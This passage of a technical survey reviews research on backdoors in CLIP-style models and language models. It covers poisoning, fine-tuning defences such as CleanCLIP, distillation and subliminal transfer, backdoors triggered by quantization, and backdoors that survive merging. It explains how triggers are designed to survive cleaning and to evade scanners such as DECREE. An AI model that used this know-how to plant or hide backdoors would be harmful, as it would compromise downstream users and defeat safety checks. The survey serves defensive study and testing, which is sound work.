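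Supervised tuning may have had such different effects in these experiments partly because some backdoors were planted more firmly than others. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a backdoored model that gave different probabilities to the attacker's command before clean training. After the same supervised tuning, the ASR was 23% for the weakest versions and up to 95% for the strongest. Measuring ASR before clean training can miss such differences, since models that give the command probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 would both score about 100% on 100 prompts.

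## Image-text models trained by contrastive learning

Many people use CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, without further training, whereas developers who build on a language model usually train it further. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a caption for each class. Others train a small classifier on its features or retrain the whole image encoder. The downstream training applied to a backdoored CLIP model may therefore range from none to full fine-tuning.

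### How poisoned pairs tie a patch to a caption

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors of length one. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs. For a batch of N pairs with image vectors I_j and caption vectors T_j, the loss on the images is

L_image = −(1/N) × the sum over j of log [exp(I_j·T_j / τ) / the sum over k of exp(I_j·T_k / τ)]

where τ is a trained constant. The full loss, L_CLIP, averages this with the same expression for captions. It falls as each image moves closer to its own caption and further from the other captions in the batch, which is why this is called contrastive learning.

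Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that an attacker needs little poisoned data to backdoor these models. In a set of 3 million captioned web images, they pasted a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the picture on some images and replaced those images' captions with others from the dataset that mentioned the target. Training then moved the embeddings of the patched images closer to those of the captions.

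The loss could also fall if the text encoder moved the captions towards the patched images, which would leave the image encoder clean. To avoid this, Carlini and Terzis used many different captions, which makes moving the patched images easier than moving every caption.

Poisoning 300 image-text pairs, or 0.01% of the data, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%. Pairs of patched images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack always failed on a model with 1 million parameters and always worked on one with 30 million.

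### Using the model without training

In zero-shot classification, the user writes a caption such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, and the model picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. The model does not change, so the backdoor remains intact. The attacker can also predict the user's classifier unusually well, because it consists of caption vectors from the published text encoder.

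In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models from scratch on the same 3 million pairs, with "banana" as the target. A BadNets-style patch had an ASR of 99.94% on ImageNet with 1,500 poisoned pairs and 95.26% with only 75. These rates are much higher than Carlini and Terzis's, perhaps because Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs instead of 30 and used poisoned captions that resembled the ones they later used for classification.

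The models were only about 19% accurate on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Bansal and colleagues also tried a stronger one, OpenAI's CLIP. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack success rate was 94.6%, and accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%.

### Linear probing gives conflicting results

Linear probing also leaves the image encoder's response to the trigger unchanged, but the user's classifier learns its classes from labelled photographs instead of captions. Bansal and colleagues trained such a classifier on their poisoned encoder and measured an ASR of 89.81%.

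Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, found almost the opposite for the same kind of patch. They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it, then trained a linear classifier on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. They also tested their own attack, BadCLIP, which uses a patch designed so that the encoder places patched images near both banana captions and real banana photographs. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

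| Study and trigger | Zero-shot | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, BadNets patch | 99.94 | 89.81 |
| Liang and colleagues, BadNets patch | 96.34 | 0.18 |
| Liang and colleagues, Blended | 97.69 | 0.05 |
| Liang and colleagues, TrojVQA | 98.21 | 0.01 |
| Liang and colleagues, BadCLIP | 98.81 | 99.14 |

TrojVQA also uses an optimised patch, together with a trigger word in the caption. The 89.81% result is a clear counterexample to Liang and colleagues' conclusion that earlier attacks can't survive in downstream tasks. Carlini and Terzis had already noticed that a backdoor can work in zero-shot classification and fail under linear probing, but did not establish why.

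One possible reason is that a poisoned image can be embedded close to the caption "a photo of a banana" without having the features that a classifier learns from photographs of bananas. BadCLIP gives patched images those features, much as *BadEncoder* did with its reference image. It was the only attack in Liang and colleagues' test that survived linear probing.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Bansal and colleagues found that patched images lay far from real bananas in their poisoned model too, yet the linear classifier still labelled most of them "banana". They trained their encoder on poisoned data throughout, whereas Liang and colleagues poisoned theirs in ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001. The longer poisoning may have tied the patch to features that a linear classifier uses. Training linear classifiers on both kinds of encoder, with the same patch and photographs,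 would test this.

The near-zero rates may also hide patched images that moved to wrong classes other than "banana", as in Saha and colleagues' tests.

### Prompt learning

Users can also adapt CLIP by training a few vectors that replace the words around each class name, while both encoders stay frozen. If these vectors enter only the text encoder, the image encoder produces the same embedding for a triggered image as it did before training. Training changes only the class embeddings, moving them towards the embeddings of the user's clean photographs.

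An inherited backdoor should therefore behave much as it does under linear probing. It would be more likely to survive if triggered images resemble photographs of the target class than if they only match its caption. This is an inference from how the method works, not a measured result.

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, describe a different attack with the same name. It plants the backdoor during prompt learning, so the results don't show what happens to a backdoor already in the encoder. The attack success rate was above 99% in most cases on 11 datasets.

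Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, tune separate prompts for each class to remove a backdoor from a pretrained model. They argue that fine-tuning the whole model gives only marginal protection against the strongest attacks and often lowers clean accuracy, especially when data are scarce.

### Supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder

Bansal and colleagues also trained the poisoned image encoder itself for ten epochs on 50 labelled images from each ImageNet class. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 0% for the BadNets, Blended and WaNet triggers, and 0.17% for a label-consistent attack, in which the attacker puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention bananas.

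Accuracy was about 41%, nearly the same as the 40% of the linear classifier on the frozen encoder, so a worse classifier doesn't explain the difference between attack success rates of 89.81% and 0%.

The backdoor also disappeared with far less data. With five photographs per class, the ASR was again 0%, but accuracy was only 12.7%, below the poisoned model's zero-shot accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder had forgotten much of its pretraining. The learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate they used for training on captions, probably contributed.

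Bansal and colleagues ran no retuning test, so it is uncertain whether the backdoor was gone. They measured how far the Blended trigger moved an image's vector, using squared distance (2 − 2 × the cosine similarity). The average distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 0.4 in a CLIP model that was never poisoned, although fine-tuning might have changed that figure too.

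These triggers were simple, and the attacker had not designed them to survive fine-tuning. The attack on CLIP encoders in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, described earlier, still worked after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean photographs.

### Why clean pairs alone fall short

A user without labels can fine-tune both encoders on clean images and captions with the original loss. This changes every weight, but it barely affected the backdoors when Bansal and colleagues trained for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs from the pretraining dataset. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

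| Loss used in clean fine-tuning | BadNets patch | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.94 | 99.45 | 99.17 | 83.58 | 18–19 |
| Image–caption loss only | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 70.12 | 18–19 |
| Within-modality loss only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 11–13 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 11.08 | 18–19 |

Fine-tuning with the image–caption loss probably has little to correct, because the model had already trained on this dataset for 64 epochs and its errors on the clean pairs should be small. The poisoned model also embeds triggered images far from their clean versions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.19 for the Blended trigger, compared with 0.80 in a never-poisoned model. Both factors slow forgetting. According to slides by Bansal and colleagues, the distance between clean and triggered images was still 1.58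 after this fine-tuning.

CleanCLIP adds a loss that compares images only with images and captions only with captions:

L = λ1 L_CLIP + λ2 L_SS

L_SS has nearly the same form as the CLIP loss, but it pairs each image with an altered copy of itself instead of its caption, and each caption with an altered copy of itself instead of its image. To lower this loss, the model has to represent an image by content that survives the alteration, without using the caption that the attacker tied to the trigger. With CleanCLIP, the distance fell from 1.62 to 0.57.

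When Bansal and colleagues used the within-modality loss alone, it also weakened the match between images and captions, so accuracy fell by about a third. The image–caption loss preserves that match. Raising λ2 from 0.5 to 8 steadily lowered the ASR of the Blended trigger and left accuracy almost unchanged.

CleanCLIP depends on its alterations resembling the trigger. The 2024 preprint of *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2026) reports that CleanCLIP fails against triggers with a clear structure, such as stripes or text. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations let it remove a faint striped pattern blended over the whole image, but it still failed against blended text. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't choose alterations to match it.

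This dependence may also explain why CleanCLIP reverses a pattern seen in ordinary image classifiers. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on clean images, the BadNets patch was easy to remove and Blended was hard. With CleanCLIP on small datasets, the patch was harder to remove than Blended.

### A trigger that resembles the target

Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP to survive this kind of fine-tuning. If patched images have nearly the same features as real bananas, training on clean banana pairs should do little to change the model's response to the patch. This reduces the conflict between fine-tuning and the backdoor, as RIPPLe and P-Trojan also aim to do. Because the clean model already places patched images near the target, the attacker needs only small changes to the weights, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

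The table gives the zero-shot attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, of BadCLIP and older attacks on OpenAI's CLIP. SIG adds a sine-wave pattern to the image, and SSBA adds a faint pattern specific to each image.

| Trigger | Before fine-tuning | After the image–caption loss only | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 96.34 | 64.52 | 17.13 |
| Blended | 97.69 | 57.85 | 18.43 |
| SIG | 80.38 | 30.89 | 21.72 |
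| SSBA | 50.28 | 3.80 | 4.13 |
| TrojVQA | 98.21 | 84.50 | 44.30 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 |

The image–caption loss alone removed more of the backdoor here than it did for Bansal and colleagues. This fits the small-error explanation, since OpenAI's CLIP hadn't trained on the clean pairs for 64 epochs. The short poisoning may also have planted weaker backdoors.

Liang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the trigger's design separately. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 74.47% when they matched the trigger only to banana captions and 65.24% when they matched it only to photographs. With both, it was 87.56%. Choosing the poisoned images more carefully raised it to 89.60%. Repeating the test with every picture of a banana removed from the clean pairs would show whether the user's own data help the backdoor survive.

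BadCLIP also evaded DECREE, a scanner for pretrained encoders. DECREE reconstructs a possible trigger and flags the encoder if the trigger is unusually small, with a score below 0.1. Encoders backdoored by four older attacks scored between 0.017 and 0.054, while one backdoored by BadCLIP scored 0.136 and a clean one scored 0.167.

A later attack, *BadCLIP++* (2026), poisons 0.3% of the data, the same share that Liang and colleagues used. The paper claims a nearly perfect ASR across five model architectures and nineteen defences, with no loss of clean accuracy. It also offers a proof that clean fine-tuning and the backdoor's training push the weights in similar directions. If these results hold up, clean contrastive fine-tuning is a poor defence against an attacker who prepares for it.

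### Cleaning depends on how the model was pretrained

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, found that CleanCLIP can fail without any special trigger. They pretrained models on two poisoned datasets, one of 3 million pairs and one of 6 million. Some models were trained with only the image–caption loss, and others also with the within-modality loss that CleanCLIP relies on. The researchers then applied CleanCLIP and counted a model as clean if its ASR was at most 5% and it had not lost much zero-shot accuracy.

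CleanCLIP worked only on the models pretrained with the image–caption loss alone. It failed on the others even after extensive tuning of its settings. The models it failed on were also more accurate, so users who choose a model for its accuracy may get a backdoor that is harder to remove.

This is probably because a model pretrained with both losses already has a low within-modality loss and still contains the backdoor. Applying the same loss again then produces small updates, as the image–caption loss did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Their results support the part about the backdoor surviving. When they used both losses during poisoned pretraining, the ASR was still 90.72% for the BadNets patch, 99.16% for Blended and 88.42% for WaNet. The accuracy gain was less consistent in their models. With the BadNets patch, accuracy was lower after pretraining with both losses (16.62%) than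 with one (19.06%).

Verma and colleagues' 5% threshold is also strict. CleanCLIP with its default settings would fail to meet it for three of the four triggers in Bansal and colleagues' tests, which all used models pretrained with the image–caption loss alone.

Verma and colleagues also left a few poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data, as might happen with data collected from the web. Only models pretrained with the image–caption loss alone could still be cleaned. Users who don't know the trigger also can't tell when to stop training.

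### Learning rate and the amount of clean data

Bansal and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate of the BadNets patch was 53.00%, 50.32% and 10.46%, respectively. The label-consistent attack's rate fell from 27.52% to 11.08%, and the WaNet backdoor was almost gone with 10,000 pairs. As in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the runs with more data also had more updates.

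The learning rate's effect is harder to assess, because none of these studies reports varying it alone. The table compares runs of CleanCLIP as a defense against a BadNets patch. CC3M is a dataset of 3 million web images, and SBU and MSCOCO are other sets of captioned photographs.

| Study and model | Clean pairs | Learning rate | ASR before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
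| Bansal and colleagues, trained on CC3M | 100,000 from CC3M | 0.00001 | 99.94% → 10.46% | 19.06% → 18.10% |
| The same model | 100,000 from SBU | 0.0005 | 99.94% → 2.5% | 19.06% → 15.14% |
| The same model | 100,000 from MSCOCO | 0.0005 | 99.94% → 29.31% | 19.06% → 15.03% |
| Bansal and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP | 250,000 from CC3M | 0.000001 | 94.6% → 17% | 58.4% → 57% |
| Liang and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP | 100,000 from CC3M | 0.0000045 | 96.34% → 17.13% | 58.69% → 53.72% |

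A learning rate 50 times higher didn't reliably remove more of the backdoor. ASR was lower with the SBU data but higher with MSCOCO, and both runs also used a larger λ2. The last two rows start from the same public model and end with almost the same ASR, but the run with the higher learning rate lost about five points of accuracy instead of one. Liang and colleagues' *BadCLIP* (2024) gives 100,000 pairs in the main paper and 10,000 in the supplementary material, so there is some doubt about the amount of data.

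Some published comparisons, such as *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), use CleanCLIP as a baseline with the settings Bansal and colleagues recommend. Better-chosen settings might therefore make CleanCLIP look stronger or weaker than it does in those comparisons.

More varied data or different settings are unlikely to be enough to remove the BadCLIP backdoor. After Liang and colleagues tried to clean their model with 100,000 SBU image-text pairs, its attack success rate was still 87.21%, and its accuracy had fallen to 49.52%.

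### Image encoders inside multimodal language models

Language models that answer questions about pictures often contain an image encoder taken from a model such as CLIP. A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. Some developers freeze the encoder and train only the connector, the language model or both. If a frozen encoder has a backdoor, it responds to the trigger in the finished system just as it did in the original model.

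The system's output still depends on the parts the developer trains. If a trigger makes the encoder give a picture the features of a banana, the system would probably describe a banana, because the connector learned from clean pictures to link those features to bananas. The system might only give a confused answer if the trigger moves the picture's features outside the range the connector was trained on. These predictions are based on how frozen backbones behave in classification, and a language model may respond differently.

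*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks on complete image-to-text models. TrojVLM makes the model insert a chosen phrase into its output, and VLOOD does the same without the original training data. Because both attacks target the complete model, their success doesn't show what a new system would inherit from a poisoned encoder.

Planting a known backdoor in a copy of the encoder before building the system would test this directly. Any cleaning of the encoder should come before the connector is trained, because later changes to the encoder would alter the features the connector was trained on.

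## Distillation, quantization and model merging

Fine-tuning starts from the poisoned weights, so an inherited backdoor stays unless training disturbs it. People also derive models in ways that need little or no fine-tuning. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), usually because the student is smaller and needs less compute to run. The student usually receives none of the teacher's weights. Quantization keeps all of the original model's weights but rounds them to fewer bits. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, so the merged model receives a share of each model's weights.

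### Why distillation usually loses the backdoor

A common form of distillation minimises

L = α L_labels + (1 − α) KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

L_labels is the ordinary loss on correct answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's. A backdoored teacher behaves normally on clean inputs, so a student that matches it on those inputs learns little about the trigger. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has the backdoor, which clean data would have to remove, whereas a distilled student would have to learn the backdoor from the clean data.

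De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six published backdoors that make Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored model into a clean Llama 2 chat model using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
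|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Several tokens together | 36.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| A mention of OpenAI | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| "SUDO" at the end of the prompt | 93.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The last row is the best evidence because the other five backdoors were weak even in the teacher. De Muri and colleagues found the trigger tokens in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

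*INK* (2023) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Four standard backdoors mostly did not transfer from teacher to student, even when both had the same architecture and training data.

### Distillation as a clean-up method

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, used distillation to remove backdoors. They copied a backdoored image classifier, reset about 20% of the copy's weights to random values, mostly in the later layers, and trained it to match the original's outputs on 2,500 clean images. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 labelled images left the ASR at 21.3%. On German traffic signs, the ASR was 0.5% after distillation and 54.9% after fine-tuning.

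The defence needs no labels, so a user can try it with any available images, but some work much better than others. The table shows the results for the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Images used for distillation | Average ASR | Highest ASR for any attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 9.9% (WaNet) | 91.6% |
| 2,500 traffic signs | 18.0% | 83.9% (WaNet) | 82.6% |
| 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet | 15.3% | 61.8% (Blended) | 91.1% |
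| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.7% | 22.6% (WaNet) | 92.0% |

Using more of the ImageNet pictures sometimes raised the ASR of the three attacks with faint triggers. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of these untampered pictures contain light noise resembling the triggers, which would expose the student to part of the teacher's backdoored behaviour.

The student kept about 80% of the poisoned weights, and Pang and colleagues ran no retuning test, so the backdoor may be suppressed rather than removed. Starting the student from an independent model would avoid inheriting those weights.

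### Clean data that contain parts of the trigger

An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary data partly contain. *INK* uses a natural image feature as the trigger, so the teacher mislabels some clean images and the student learns from those wrong labels. The student's attack success rate was about as high as the teacher's, and sometimes higher.

De Muri and colleagues did something similar with text. Their trigger consists of three common words that rarely occur together. The teacher misbehaves only when all three are present, but each word alone slightly raises the probability that the teacher gives to the kind of answer the attacker wants. Distillation exposes the student to many of these small shifts, and it learns to add them up. When the researchers removed every Alpaca example containing any of the three words, the backdoor transferred less strongly, and the transfer grew stronger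 as they put the examples back. Most of the effect came from examples with just one of the words.

The experiments tested two backdoors, one that makes the model comply with harmful requests and one that makes it answer in French. The table gives the student's rates in per cent.

| Teacher → student | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without | French answers, with trigger | French answers, without |
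|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 21.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

The French backdoor clearly passed to all three students, including the one from a different developer, so transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights. The evidence that the harmful-request backdoor transferred is weaker. The Mistral student complied just as often without the trigger, so it shows no sign of a backdoor. The Qwen student answered 45.3% of harmful requests even without the trigger, and correcting for this reduces its 63.3% rate with the trigger to about 33%.

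The attacker has to guess which dataset the user will distil on. In one test with Llama 3 models, a trigger chosen for Alpaca had an attack success rate (ASR) of 23.9% when the user distilled on Alpaca, but 7.8% when they distilled on a set of real conversations and 8.9% on programming tasks. Even students distilled from a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests. Choosing trigger words from all three datasets raised the ASR to 59.9% on conversations and 36.9% on programming.

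A user who lacks suitable data may distil on synthetic or unrelated inputs. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* reports that these inputs can also transfer a backdoor, and proposes a defence that reduces the risk. Distillation data can introduce a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) altered images so that a clean teacher gave them the target label, then added triggers to them, and the student learned the backdoor.

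### Triggers that also fool clean models

Some attackers optimise the trigger on a stand-in student model while planting the backdoor in the teacher. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) did this for images, assuming that the attacker knows the student's training data. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to text classifiers. The attack success rate was at least 98% in the teachers and ranged from 60% to almost 100% in nine students across five tasks. With ordinary triggers, it fell from 100% to below 20% after distillation.

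These figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor the students inherited. Cheng and colleagues chose candidate trigger words that occur only in training examples with the target label. For customer reviews, the final trigger was "bonus" and "faster", which a clean classifier could easily learn to treat as signs of a good review. They report that the trigger stayed active even when the teacher was clean. When they varied how much the student relied on the teacher's outputs, the ASR ranged from 50% to 90% and was never lower than in a student trained without distillation. The trigger may therefore flip up to half the reviews without an inherited backdoor.

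*BackWeak* (2025) makes this criticism more generally, arguing that many attacks built with a stand-in student are largely adversarial perturbations, changes to the input that also mislead clean models. Cleaning the teacher wouldn't help against these perturbations. The right baseline b for the corrected ASR is the ASR of a student distilled from a clean teacher and tested on the same triggered inputs.

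### Shared starting weights and unrelated data

Backdoors may also pass through data that have nothing to do with them if the student and teacher started as the same model. Suppose both start from weights θ₀ and the attacker's training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On some set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd, and

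d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher whatever the topic of the inputs, unless Jd is zero. For a well-hidden backdoor, Jd is nearly zero on inputs without the trigger, because the attacker trained the teacher to behave normally there. Transfer through unrelated data should therefore be possible but slow.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher model, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, that answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students with the same base model trained only on number sequences from the teacher. All three students that trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for 90,000 sequences learned the backdoor. Another student trained on only the numbers the teacher had written, and first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples.

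In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), number sequences transferred the teacher's knowledge of a benchmark to the student, but not a backdoor that caused refusals. The paper's explanation, which fits the formula, is that benchmark knowledge changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions, while a backdoor leaves them unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. *Beyond Owls* suggests that an experiment with too few sequences could also miss a backdoor that would transfer with more.

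Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a simpler version, in which a teacher model instructed to love some animal writes number sequences, and a student trained on them comes to mention that animal more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended heavily on LoRA's rank. A clean Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on 10,000 sequences from a wolf-loving teacher, the student did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

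The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. A rank-8 student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Testing under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another. Nief and colleagues tested preferences, not backdoors, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning would also block the transfer in *Beyond Owls*.

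### Distillation on the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each word. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) studied this method in models that process images and text. It found that a backdoor passed to the student when a few training inputs contained the visual trigger, even though the data included no malicious answers. Checking only the answers in a distillation dataset would therefore miss the attack.

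The training loss here is usually the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), where p is the student's distribution and q the teacher's. For a possible next word with student probability p and teacher probability q, gradient descent raises the student's score in proportion to

p × (KL − ln(p/q))

This example assumes that the teacher gives the attacker's word a probability of 0.9 when the trigger is present, and it treats all other words as one alternative. If the student gives the attacker's word a probability of 0.001, the push toward that word is about 0.009. If the student gives it 0.1, the push is about 0.40, more than 40 times as strong. The backdoor would grow slowly at first and then speed up, so a low attack success rate early in training is weak evidence that the student won't inherit it.

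*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) puts the trigger in 2% of the inputs and compares the teacher's original scores with versions in which the trigger's effect is removed or misdirected. It concludes that the student learns the backdoor only if the trigger shifts the teacher's probabilities in a consistent direction. It subtracts the rate of the same behaviour without the trigger from the ASR, so that a general change in behaviour isn't counted as a backdoor.

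### Hidden layers and dormant backdoors

Some users also train the student to match the teacher's hidden layers. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) addresses the risk that a downloaded teacher will pass on a backdoor, and proposes a more robust form of this method. Hidden layers probably reveal more about the backdoor than outputs do, because neurons that detect the trigger may respond slightly to clean inputs even when the final answer doesn't change. In the formula for shared weights, matching more layers adds rows to J, which can only increase ‖Jd‖.

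*Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher, where detection tools miss them, and become active in a student after distillation on clean data. Users should therefore test the student as well as the teacher. Fine-tuned models need the same second test, because the models by Gloaguen and colleagues misbehaved only after fine-tuning.

### Quantization

Rounding usually changes a model's behaviour little, so it should also preserve a backdoor. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, spaced 0.0078 apart, and with 4 bits there are 16, spaced 0.133 apart. Rounding moves each weight by at most half the spacing Δ. If the errors behave like random numbers, they change the sum of weights times inputs x by about

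(Δ/√12) × ‖x‖

With ‖x‖ = 10, the quantization error is 0.02 at 8 bits and 0.38 at 4 bits. A backdoor that favours the target label by a margin of 8 would easily survive quantization at either precision.

But the errors need not be random, because whoever chose the weights also determined how they round. If all the errors push the sum in the same direction, the change can be as large as (Δ/2) × √n × ‖x‖, where n is the number of inputs. For n = 768, that is 48 times the typical value, or about 18 at 4 bits. This gap could allow a model to behave well until someone rounds its weights.

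Quantization can activate harmful behavior hidden in a model. In 2021, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues made image classifiers that behaved normally at full precision but, once quantized, lost accuracy, misclassified chosen images or responded to a trigger. Of the countermeasures they tried, only retraining consistently removed the effect. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues made language models that seemed harmless at full precision but, once quantized with common rounding methods, wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content or refused harmless requests.

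A user should run safety tests on the exact version they will deploy. A test of the 8-bit version doesn't cover the 4-bit version, because their weights are rounded differently.

### Merging by averaging

People merge models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model to combine their skills without further training. In the simplest method, each merged weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the original models. If those models are similar enough, the merged model's margin for the backdoor's target label on a triggered input is roughly the average of their margins.

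Suppose a backdoored model has a margin of +8, where a positive margin gives the target label, and each clean model has a margin of −5. Averaging the backdoored model with one clean model gives (8 − 5)/2 = +1.5, so the backdoor survives. Averaging it with two gives (8 − 5 − 5)/3 = −0.67, so the backdoor disappears. With one backdoored model among n, the margin is −5 + 13/n. If the weights are unequal, the backdoor survives when the backdoored model's share exceeds 5/13, or about 38%.

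The ASR before merging doesn't show the margin. Models that give the attacker's output probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 both have an ASR near 100%, but their margins in log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. Averaging each with a clean model whose margin is −5 removes the first backdoor (−0.2) but not the second (+2.1).

The example also assumes that the other models are clean. If all of them descend from one poisoned pretrained model, each may have a positive margin, and in that case averaging won't dilute the backdoor. Removing a backdoor this way requires models with a different origin, but averaging generally produces a usable model only when the models descend from the same pretrained model.

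Real networks aren't linear in their weights, so the threshold can fall almost anywhere. In Min and colleagues' experiment with mixed weights, the threshold depended on how they had cleaned the other model.

Published results on merging are mixed. In 2024, Arora and colleagues proposed merging as a defence against backdoors in language models. They found that merging a backdoored model with others for the same task greatly reduced the attack success rate, even when some of the others were also backdoored. BadMerging, an attack from the same year, plants a backdoor designed to work across a range of merging weights, so one malicious contributor can compromise the merged model. Merging is therefore a reasonable defence against backdoors that weren't designed to survive it.

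### Merging adapters

Users who combine LoRA adapters often add the updates at full strength instead of averaging them. In the example, the backdoored adapter raises the margin by 13, from −5 to +8. Adding any number of clean adapters that don't affect triggered inputs leaves the margin at +8.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took a mathematics adapter and a programming adapter, put a backdoor in one and merged the two. One backdoor inserted "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI, and another made answers about Joe Biden negative. The table gives the share of answers containing "Amazon" and a score from 0 to 100 for how positive the Biden answers were. Clean adapters scored 73–78 for positivity, alone or merged.

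| Backdoored adapter | "Amazon", alone → merged | Biden score, alone → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% → 80% | 31.8 → 45.4 |
| Programming | 85% → 55% | 29.7 → 60.0 |

The backdoors weakened but survived, and the merged models still did better than plain Llama 2 at both mathematics and programming. Liu and colleagues added the matrices before multiplying them, which gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

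The last two terms belong to neither adapter and may explain part of the weakening. The "Amazon" rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test questions. With so few, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

Merging also lets an attacker add a backdoor to somebody else's adapter without training it further. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter on malicious data alone and merged it with a clean mathematics adapter. The merged adapter inserted "Amazon" in 90% of answers about OpenAI and solved mathematics problems about as well as the clean one (29.9% correct, against 30.2%). A republished copy of a popular adapter therefore deserves as much suspicion as a new adapter.

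Much of the backdoor sat in the part of the adapter that changes the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. Removing that part from the mathematics adapter lowered the "Amazon" rate from 92.5% to 35% without reducing mathematics accuracy. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found a backdoor in the same place in a different model, where replacing activations in the middle and later feed-forward layers cut the trigger's success from 73% to 3%. Dropping the feed-forward part is an easy precaution for tasks that don't need it, though an attacker who expected this could train only the attention part.

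Liu and colleagues also merged in a defensive adapter trained on harmless answers to prompts containing the trigger, so this defence requires knowing the trigger. It lowered the "Amazon" rate from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the training data lowered the rate further but did not remove the backdoor.

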